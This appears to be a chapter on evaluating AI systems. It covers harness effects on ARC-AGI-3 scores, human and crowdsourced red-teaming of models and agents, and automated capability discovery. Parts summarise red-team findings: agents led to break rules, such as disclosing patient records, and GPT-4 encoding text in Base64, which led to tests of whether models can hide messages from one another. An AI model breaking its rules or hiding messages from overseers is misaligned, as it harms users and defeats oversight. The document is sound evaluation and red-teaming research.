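GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI, because the model had finished commercial video games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness.

On each turn, this harness gave the model the current grid as text. The model reasoned privately, then replied with an action and perhaps a short note. The harness kept the reply but deleted the reasoning, so on the next turn the model could see what it had done but not why. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record had room for only about 42 grids. On a level where people need 50 actions, a model would no longer be able to see its first moves by the time it finished.

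OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. With compaction, the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the published human replays that the average human tester scored 48%.

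The 38.3% score often appears next to the 7.8% that the model scored on the official leaderboard, but the two scores come from different sets of games. Comparing them makes the improvement look almost fivefold, when it was slightly less than threefold. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether the reasoning or the compaction mattered more.

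OpenAI sells the model, so it had an interest in showing that the official score was too low. But its explanation is plausible, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment on the public games. If the model had been trained on those games, that would have helped it under both harnesses, so it would not easily explain the difference in scores.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the semi-private games for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how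 much a model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
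| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Most reports quote the best score with each harness, 62.7% (for $26,098) and 99.9% (for $18,817), but the two runs also differ in reasoning effort. Scores with the two harnesses differ by about 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort.

More reasoning usually raised scores a lot with the Standard harness but made little difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that much of the extra reasoning in the Standard runs repeated work the model had already done on the previous move.

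In the Standard scores, Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. It could also be chance. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, probably mean nothing.

The better runs also cost less. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The runs without reasoning cost the most, probably because a system that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, each of which adds to the cost, until it reaches the action limit.

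Many readers first saw 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had also published this comparison, and explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The same article reports that a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. This seems to be another mismatched comparison, because the 30.2% is a semi-private score, while a table in Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists Nvidia's result as self-reported on the public games.

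### Harnesses that do more than remember

Some harnesses also give the model tools and a method. A team at Duke University that worked with ARC Prize before the launch built an early one. It stores every frame of the game and lets the model write short programs to search and transform that history. On a variant of the public game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without it.

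The results on TR87 and BP35 are weak evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion that specially built harnesses work on the games their designers have seen and fail on others. The foundation had asked for harnesses aimed at three public games, and neither of these was among them. The Decoder calls TR87 a known environment, but if the designers had not seen it, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. BP35 was not especially hard for people to start, since at least ten of the 14 who tried it completed six or more of its nine levels. An agent by the same Duke team scored 50.2% across the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, so the agent was uneven but far from useless.

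Schema, a later harness (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works in a four-step cycle. The model first writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame from the current frame and an action. The harness then replays every move made so far and lists the ones the program gets wrong, and the model revises the program. Next, the model searches inside the program for a series of moves that should win the level. Finally, the harness plays those moves one at a time and stops as soon as the real game differs from the prediction.

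With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in its ordinary coding harness. It needed only 57% as many actions as the human baselines add up to. Together with OpenAI's experiment, this work gives four scores for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, on the same 25 games:

| Harness | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| With retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
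| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

The first two scores come from OpenAI and the other two from Zeng and colleagues, so the runs may differ in other ways. Even so, a range of 83 points would be hard to explain if the harness had no effect.

To find out which parts of Schema matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts:

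| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Stopping after a failed prediction made the largest difference. In one level, the agent without this check assumed that refuelling stations worked more than once. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong and ran out of energy.

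Schema also helped GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. This is evidence that Schema is more than a collection of tricks for ARC-AGI-3. But Schema's makers measured all these results themselves, on public games.

Readers should also check how many runs a self-reported score is based on. Banwait's system averaged 59.4% in a single pass through the public games and 72.5% when Banwait took the best result for each game from several runs. Choosing the best results afterwards raised the average by 13 points, about the same size as the drop from removing one of Schema's components.

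### What the action count leaves out

Only moves in the real game count as actions, so a harness like Schema can try thousands of moves in its own copy of the game before making one that counts. The human testers had to plan in their heads, without a program or a notepad. Comparing their action counts with Schema's is a fair way to measure how much contact each needed with the real game, but it leaves out how much work each did between moves.

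ARC Prize likewise treats Astra's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools when the test harness lets the model run code. In its tests with such a harness, Astra wrote a maze solver, a program for fights and another to predict the paths of moving guards, all for a single game.

The score also leaves out cost, and people solved games for much less money. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved. People solved 42% of the public games they tried, so at that rate each solved game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

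ARC Prize suggests comparing the machine's cost more closely with that of the energy a human brain uses, which it puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the price of using a model also covers chips, buildings and profit. Prices for the same task also vary widely. The community leaderboard lists a 99.0% public score that cost $400 in all, or $16 per game, and a 38.1% score that cost $18,000.

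The testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. Either ARC Prize made an exception or the policy is out of date. Strictly enforcing the limit would have stopped every run before it finished and lowered Astra's scores.

Some evidence suggests that counting actions adds less than the foundation expected. Before the launch, it thought that even a system able to solve the games would need many more actions than people. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Results from Zeng and colleagues fit this. In its coding harness, Claude Fable 5 won 14 of the 25 public games (56%) with an RHAE of 58.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 15 (60%) with an RHAE of 62.3%. For these models, the percentage of games won would have given nearly the same score. The action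 count is still useful for exposing systems that win by trying everything.

### Whether perception is the limit

When a system scores badly, evaluators want to know which ability it lacks. ARC Prize and Banwait disagree about this. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the way models see the grids does not hold them back, because Claude Opus 4.6 received the same frames in the same format with and without the Duke harness, yet its score on TR87 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% with the harness. This argument is flawed because the harness let the model process frames with its own programs, which could have done part of the perception by finding the objects in a grid.

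In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out the rule behind it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never concluded that it should turn the bucket and then pour to copy the target picture. In other games, the models mistook the game for *Tetris* or *Breakout* and wasted moves testing their rules.

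These recordings are good evidence that the models could recognize at least some of what mattered, but weaker evidence that they couldn't reason about it, because the harness deleted their reasoning after every move. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering which game it was playing, as would any player who forgot every conclusion. The foundation also used AI systems for much of the analysis, although a person checked the findings.

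Banwait argues the opposite, that perception determines success in these games. When a grid is sent as thousands of numbers, the model has trouble telling which cells are next to each other, so it wastes actions rediscovering walls and shapes. Banwait's system, Sarbloh, therefore uses ordinary code to turn each grid into a labelled map and a short briefing. The briefing separates facts the code can calculate, such as how many steps away an object is, from guesses about what objects are for. Each guess comes with a test that takes one action. For example, if the briefing suggests that a blue and orange square is the player, it also suggests pressing an arrow key to see whether the square moves.

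The most striking evidence comes from giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| An image | 12–24 |
| An image and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run code | 6 |

People need about ten actions for this level. However, Banwait tried each form only once, and it is unclear how one trial could produce a range such as 12–24. In a second experiment, the model failed a harder level with only images but solved it in six actions with a written briefing. The briefing explained the game's rules as well as what was on the screen. It gave the model the understanding that ARC Prize believes models lack, so the result supports either side.

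A more direct test is to run the whole system with and without its briefing. Sarbloh scored 59.4% on the public games without it and 63.5% with it. Each score comes from a single run, and the two runs may have differed in at least one other setting. A gain of four points is also small for something that is supposed to determine the score.

Two other findings count against Banwait's claim, at least for the strongest models. In the tests by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same with images as with grids of numbers. Astra scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's own tests. If those tests sent the frames as text, as OpenAI's did, then a model that can remember what it has worked out can score very well from text.

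Perception may matter more for smaller models with little computing power. Sarbloh runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a single graphics processor. It scored 16.53 out of 100 in the prize competition, where the first milestone winner had scored 1.21. But that winner used an older model, so Sarbloh's perception code may not explain most of the difference. Sarbloh also scored far lower on the hidden games than on the public ones. This may be partly because the hidden games were unfamiliar, and partly because the competition allowed only nine hours for the whole set.

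### Whether a general system should need help

Chollet defends testing models without special software. According to The Decoder, he argues that ordinary people at the testing centre solve the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well. Testing a model with a harness full of advice about the games would measure the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness. This objection applies well to parts of Sarbloh, whose code looks for things like a move counter or a row of remaining lives.

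It applies much less to retained reasoning and compaction. Neither contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. Its models also learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, so OpenAI argues that a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions they will rarely meet. The human comparison also supports OpenAI here, because the human testers could remember their thoughts from one key press to the next.

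ARC Prize can reply that its harness does allow memory, provided the model writes down what it needs. Astra's notes show that this can work: they used a compact shorthand of its own for the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of its next moves. ARC Prize believes that a future general system should be able to pass the test by keeping notes like these. The Standard harness also treats all developers alike. If two models each used their own adapter, a difference between their scores might come from the adapters.

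Each harness seems right for a different claim. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do, because it shows Astra succeeding under reasonable conditions with no hints about the games. The Standard score is safer for ranking Astra against models from other companies, though it will favour any model that happens to take good notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is better than choosing one.

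### What ARC Prize concludes from Astra's score

ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed human level on its measure of action efficiency. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. RHAE reflects almost none of this lead because it caps level scores. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do.

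The foundation does not conclude that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The foundation had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Chollet's argument doesn't imply that it would. He claims that any AGI could solve these games, which leaves open whether a less capable system could too. The games have fixed rules, clear goals and no element of chance, while much of what people learn to do has none of these features.

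The score also can't show whether Astra adapts quickly or had already practised on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that models that did well on its earlier tests had practised in this way. It reported no separate check for such practice when it published Astra's results.

Later models have almost no room to improve on Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. Banwait's table already lists a self-reported score of about 99.9% on the public games for Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash with such an adapter. The next entry lists 99.99% for GPT-5.5, apparently by mistake for Astra, so the table needs confirmation. Developers have turned to other tests to compare models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, with Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on programming and office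 work. Fable 5.2 leads on the programming test with 69.9% to Astra's 65.5%, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the office test. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness can still show differences between new models, since the best score with it in Astra's table is 62.7%.

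## Probing with human testers

ARC-AGI-3 gives every system the same games, regardless of how it plays them. A human tester, by contrast, can change the task after each answer, follow up anything odd, and judge work that no program can score. But for each exercise, the organisers have to make many decisions that the designers of a fixed test make only once, and these decisions affect what the testers find.

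### Origins

Researchers at Facebook and several universities wanted a benchmark that would not saturate. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes their website, where people wrote items to fool a current language model. Other people checked the apparent errors so that a badly written item didn't count against the model. The validated error rate, the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of items people wrote, ranged from 33% to 44% on the first four tasks.

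One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of this skill could not get above 50% on items from the later adversarial rounds. The low scores are partly by design, since people wrote the items to make such models fail. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the items might be unnatural and might depend too much on the model that people were trying to fool. They suggested using several models of different designs and keeping ordinary items in the test. The adversarial items for this task cost about $1 each to write and check, compared with $0.50–0.64 for ordinary ones.

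A year later, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things in 38,961 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned the testers to 12 models, which combined three sizes with four degrees of safety work, and did not tell them which model they had. According to an automated harm score, only the models trained on human preferences became harder to provoke into harmful replies as they got larger. The exercise measured tendencies and safeguards, not abilities, but the paper describes the procedure in unusual detail and is still useful to anyone planning a similar exercise.

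### The question, the testers and their access

CSET recommends that organisers make clear what an exercise should measure. Testers know which results would count if the question is "Can this model, given a debugger and two days, find an unknown flaw in a program of 10,000 lines?", but not if the plan is only "We will red-team the model for safety." According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, the company begins with open questions about the model and with threat models, which describe who might harm whom and how, and uses these to decide which testers to recruit.

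Crowdworkers can recognise an insult, but when some of Anthropic's testers asked for bomb-making instructions, Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the testers could tell if the answers were correct. Testing specialised abilities requires specialists. For its o1 models, OpenAI had scientists assess plans for biology experiments. Testers from outside the company also reduce conflicts of interest, but they can bring new ones, because early access may give them an advantage in their own research or business.

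OpenAI distinguishes four kinds of access, each suited to different questions:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Early signs of the model's abilities | Often hard to use, so it may not show everything the model can do |
| Before release, some safeguards | Abilities added by later training, and how well refusals work | Differs from the product |
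| Before release, all safeguards | How well filters and other outer defences work | May lack the monitoring of the live product |
| After release | How the whole product holds up | Users already have it |

Testers may choose a model without safeguards to measure ability, but they may underestimate it if it also lacks the later training that makes models useful, which is the drawback in the first row. Tools also affect what testers find, and CSET advises testing whole systems where possible because some failures appear only when a model exchanges data with other software.

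*Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 red-teamers, reports that testing often takes place after a product is finished and just before its release. This leaves little time to change the design in response to the results. Few of the interviewees used research on actual users to decide what to look for.

### Time, pay and instructions

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples and definitions of harm. Two exercises meant to test the same system for the same harm may therefore have little else in common.

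To see whether wording matters, Feffer and colleagues produced 45 versions of real instructions and used them in 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. The testers were AI models, so people may respond differently. Still, organisers lose little by publishing their instructions, and without them readers can't tell what the testers were looking for.

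How testers are paid also affects how they search. Anthropic paid most of its testers $7.50–9.50 for every five conversations, whatever they found. Some saved effort by reusing one template with different words filled in, which produced many attempts but little variety. Paying per success encourages testers to repeat whatever worked. A bonus for the first person to find something new gives testers a reason to keep exploring, but it also rewards luck and speed. When the goal is to measure what a system can do, it seems sensible to pay specialists by the hour and add a bonus for findings that another person can reproduce.

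Organisers have a duty to look after testers, who may spend days reading disturbing material. Ganguli and colleagues warned people in advance, let them choose topics they could tolerate and surveyed their mood. Most reported enjoying the work.

### Judging and recording a finding

Testers and organisers can easily disagree about what counts as a success. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), depending on the scale and on whether the original tester's rating was included. It was 0.49 for a simple yes-or-no rating with the tester included. If raters count 35% of attempts as successes, which is about what the testers reported, that level of agreement means that two raters disagree about almost a quarter of the attempts.

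Clear criteria written beforehand should help. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the system Scale AI uses for its clients. Graders first rate what the user asked for without seeing the answer, because a harmless answer makes a request look innocent. They then rate how much the answer helped by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while someone who receives working code only has to choose a target. The two ratings together determine how serious the finding is.

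Scale sells this service, and its post gives no evidence that using two ratings improves agreement. Separating them still makes sense, because only the rating of the answer is relevant to measuring ability. Writing a program that scans for weaknesses takes the same skill whether the user wants to check their own code or attack a named victim, although Scale treats the second case as far more serious. Expert judges should also run the program to check that it works.

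OpenAI asks testers to record the full exchange, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. For a claim about ability, the record should also include the model version, the tools, the failed attempts and every hint the tester gave. Someone else should repeat the successful input in fresh conversations. If it works in nine out of ten, the first success was probably not luck.

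### When to stop

Money usually decides when testing stops, but the findings themselves give some indication of whether more testing would be worthwhile. *STADS* (2018) compares software testing to a biologist's survey of species. If most of the species in the survey have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. An estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking makes this precise:

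chance that the next session finds something new ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of sessions, and f₁ is the number of kinds of finding that have appeared exactly once. If 400 sessions have produced eight such kinds, the estimate is 8/400, or 2%, and another day of the same testing will probably add little. If only 20 sessions have produced those eight kinds, the estimate is 40%, and it is too early to stop.

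The formula assumes that the next session will resemble the earlier ones. This is only roughly true, because people learn, get bored and copy tricks that worked. A low value also applies only to the testers and instructions used. Anthropic staff informally found successful types of attack that do not appear in the crowdworkers' 38,961 conversations. Organisers can calculate the estimate separately for each group of testers and bring in a different kind of tester before they stop.

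### Searching for ability in hacking contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, invited outside teams to get the best performance they could from AI agents. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two hacking contests in which these agents competed with human teams. Each challenge hides a short piece of text that contestants can reach only by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw, so grading is automatic. The tasks were fixed, and the teams building the agents searched for better harnesses and prompts before the contests.

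Palisade had reason to think that one team's best effort can greatly underestimate what an AI system can do. Researchers had reported that AI agents solved up to 40% of an earlier set of hacking challenges. Another group reached 92% with the same model, GPT-4o, after working on the agent for five weeks.

The first contest had 20 challenges, 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Of 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. The second had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. These are the results of four of the seven agents:

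| Agent | Preparation | First contest: solved (rank) | Second contest: solved (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 of 20 (20th) | 20 of 62 (859th) |
| Palisade's Claude Code | Existing product with a suitable prompt | 19 of 20 (21st) | 5 of 62 (2,496th) |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 of 20 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | Earlier Palisade design | 14 of 20 (66th) | 2 of 62 (3,199th) |

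Palisade chose the first set of challenges so that React&Plan would solve about half of them. Instead, five of the seven agents solved 18 or 19. Petrov and Volkov credit the outside teams, but the evidence is mixed, because Palisade's own entry based on an existing product solved as many challenges as the best outside entry. The first contest was also too easy to separate an agent with 500 hours of preparation from one with 17.

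Low results in the second contest were partly due to how the agents were run. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with other machines, which Palisade's harness handled poorly. *CAI* (2025) reports that its agent was in 22nd place when it was switched off after three hours. The human teams carried on for days, and the agent dropped to 859th, so its final ranking understates what it could do. Petrov and Volkov's estimate from this contest, that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that take a typical contestant about an hour, may be too low for the same reason.

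Open contests also depend on who takes part. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents. None of them accepted, but another joined uninvited.

### Judging work that has no answer key

People can also assess work for which nobody could write a marking scheme in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written them review its answers. Neither paper was public, so the agent could not look up the findings. Both had been submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other a way to detect when new data differ from what a model was built for.

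The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days per question, $3,000 for model usage, and additional compute for experiments. It reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset a complete paper each time. Most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted it would get stuck on technical errors.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In each run, the agent started with reasonable ideas. Within ten hours, it had dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and it never started again. On one question, it tried a few signals, all of which failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. It left more than half of its model budget unspent both times. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same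 failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

An automatic score for the engineering would have been excellent, while a score for the finished papers would not have reflected how much the agent could do. The expert reviews and the logs showed both the strong engineering and the weak papers. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed, which may have led it to submit weak negative results. The study supports the claim that these agents failed on these questions under these conditions, and both models now have successors.

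### A large test of safeguards

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the biggest public red-teaming competition up to that time, run by the company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute. For a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make agents based on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

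The prizes totaled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Participants earned them for the number of successes, speed and being first. An AI judge decided each case quickly, and participants could appeal to human experts at the institute.

A tester succeeded when an agent did something forbidden, such as disclosing a patient's records to the wrong person. The agent could already open the records, so the competition measured safeguards rather than ability. Consistent with this, a model's score on a difficult science test did not reliably predict how well it resisted the testers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held such competitions repeatedly since late 2025, with US and UK government institutes and major developers as partners.

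### What people find and what they cannot measure

Human testers notice behaviors that no one thought to test for. OpenAI's red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. The company then built further tests of whether one model could hide a message that another could read. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and their recordings became the basis of a repeatable check.

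Human testers can also overturn the result of a fixed test. Anthropic's earlier benchmarks had indicated that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it noticeably safer, but crowdworkers found the prompted models no harder to break than those without the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed questions may have been less adversarial than a determined person.

However, testing with humans does not provide a meaningful failure rate. In the agent competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7%, presumably because it divides by sessions, which can contain many attempts. Neither figure predicts how often ordinary users will see a failure, because the participants were trying to cause one. The interface also affects the rate. Anthropic showed its testers two answers at every turn and let them pick the worse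 one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 19%.

Comparisons between systems have similar problems. OpenAI's o3 joined the agent competition late, when participants had already practised on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. CSET suggests measuring how much testers have to edit a prompt to get past each model version's safeguards. That would be easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure effort, because a small edit can take days to find.

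Organisers also cannot prove that they covered everything. In 38,961 red-team conversations with Anthropic's models, nobody asked for a malicious program, even though the models had been trained partly on code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams are particularly likely to miss problems when they have little access or few resources.

### Whether findings reflect the testers' skill

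Critics can reasonably object that these exercises measure the testers as much as the system. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were far more effective than others. Suppose an expert succeeds in 30% of conversations with a model and a novice in 2%. If two experts and eight novices hold 100 conversations each, the overall success rate is 7.6%. With five of each, the rate for the same model is 16%.

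Organisers can limit the effect of differences in testers' skill by having several teams test each system, or by assigning testers to systems at random so that every system faces a similar mix of skill. When Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the most prolific testers and for differences in skill, their main comparisons between models did not change significantly. These methods make comparisons between systems more reliable, but the measured rate of successful attacks would still be different with a more expert group.

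Organisers should also log the testers' effort. Readers can't make sense of CAI's final rank, for example, without knowing that its developers stopped after three hours. But hours don't measure skill, as the agent with 17 hours of preparation showed in Palisade's first contest.

Organisers can also replay successful inputs on other models, so that differences between testers don't affect the comparison. The agent competition's organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most models broke their rules for nearly all behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour. Attacks that worked on well-defended models tended to work on weaker ones too, so the findings were not specific to one person's conversation with one model.

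Replaying attacks favors models that were absent from the original exercise, because attacks worked best on the models for which people had developed them. Even if such a model resists every replayed attack, a person might still break it by adapting one. For a fairer comparison between two models, the evaluator can use equal numbers of attacks developed on each, or use attacks developed on a third model.

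The objection is weaker when the claim is that a system can do something, since a skilled tester may simply be better at finding an existing ability. But a tester can also supply the difficult step without noticing. If a security expert tells a model which function to inspect and the model then finds the flaw, it has shown less ability than if it had found the flaw by searching the whole program. The evaluator can rerun the task without the hint and credit the model only with what it can still do. Testing whether the model would make a novice more capable requires a separate, controlled trial with novices.

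## Probing with automated testers

Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using AI models instead. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a trained classifier to flag offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies. The study measured the chatbot's tendencies, but the same approach can also be used to test for abilities.

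Most automated testers now work in a loop:

1. The tester, a language model, proposes a task.
2. The target, the model under evaluation, attempts the task, preferably several times.
3. A grader scores the answers.
4. The tester sees the result and uses it to choose the next task.
5. An archive stores the findings, and the tester has to propose something that differs from what is already there.

Without the archive, a tester that found one weakness could spend the rest of its budget on variations of that weakness. The fourth step makes the process adversarial probing, because a model that writes 10,000 questions without looking at any answers is only writing a large fixed test.

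### A search for variety

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) built a loop to find as many different abilities and failures as possible. The loop starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the tester receives an earlier task that the target solved and summaries of other tasks, then writes a new task as a short program. The program contains two versions of the task, the instructions for the target and a scoring rule. If the task has one right answer, the rule checks for it. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the response.

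The tester has up to five rounds to correct its program. It sees how the target does and can make the task harder or easier. GPT-4o then compares the task with the five most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The target gets five attempts and passes if at least three succeed. This is a coarse measure, because a target that succeeds on 30% of attempts would pass about one time in six.

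With GPT-4o as both tester and target, 5,000 rounds cost about $450 and left 1,330 tasks in the archive, or 34 cents per task. That is about a third of what Dynabench paid people for an adversarial item. Across the 25 groups of tasks, GPT-4o passed 1,187 and failed 143. It passed all 41 tasks on interpreting and drafting legal text but only 17 of the 31 on advanced mathematics. About 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end, so the search was far from finished.

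Lu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check the tasks and the grading. The crowdworkers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The other 7.8% would be about 104 of the 1,330 tasks, and GPT-4o failed only 143. If it failed most of the invalid tasks, most of its apparent weaknesses could have been faults in the tasks.

The grader's agreement with people, measured by a statistic called F1, was 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of the grader's passes that people also pass) with recall (the share of people's passes that the grader also passes):

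F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This F1 of 0.86 is also less impressive than it looks, because if people accepted three quarters of the answers, a grader that passed everything would get the same score, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1. Agreement was worst on the tasks that people found very difficult, which matter most to an evaluator looking for surprising abilities. People passed far fewer answers as tasks got harder, while the grader's pass rate hardly changed.

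Some of the examples that the paper highlights also look doubtful:

- GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle that the researchers say they could not find online. The version printed in their appendix matches the "zebra puzzle" that *Life International* published in 1962 almost word for word, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer.
- GPT-4o had to describe an object from three views. The side view is five units tall, including a triangular top, and the triangle's height is three. That leaves a block two units tall underneath, but GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, and the paper counts this as a success.
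- GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which counted as a failure. A program that followed the steps literally would do the same, because after the second step the sentence contains "Dog" and not "dog".

Other findings hold up. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12.

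Someone also has to decide which tasks in a long archive matter. Crowdworkers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, too many for a useful filter, and the model's own choices were no better, so Lu and colleagues chose the examples by hand. They recommend using the method alongside existing tests. So far, it has covered only single questions in text, with no tools or longer work.

### A search that starts from known mistakes

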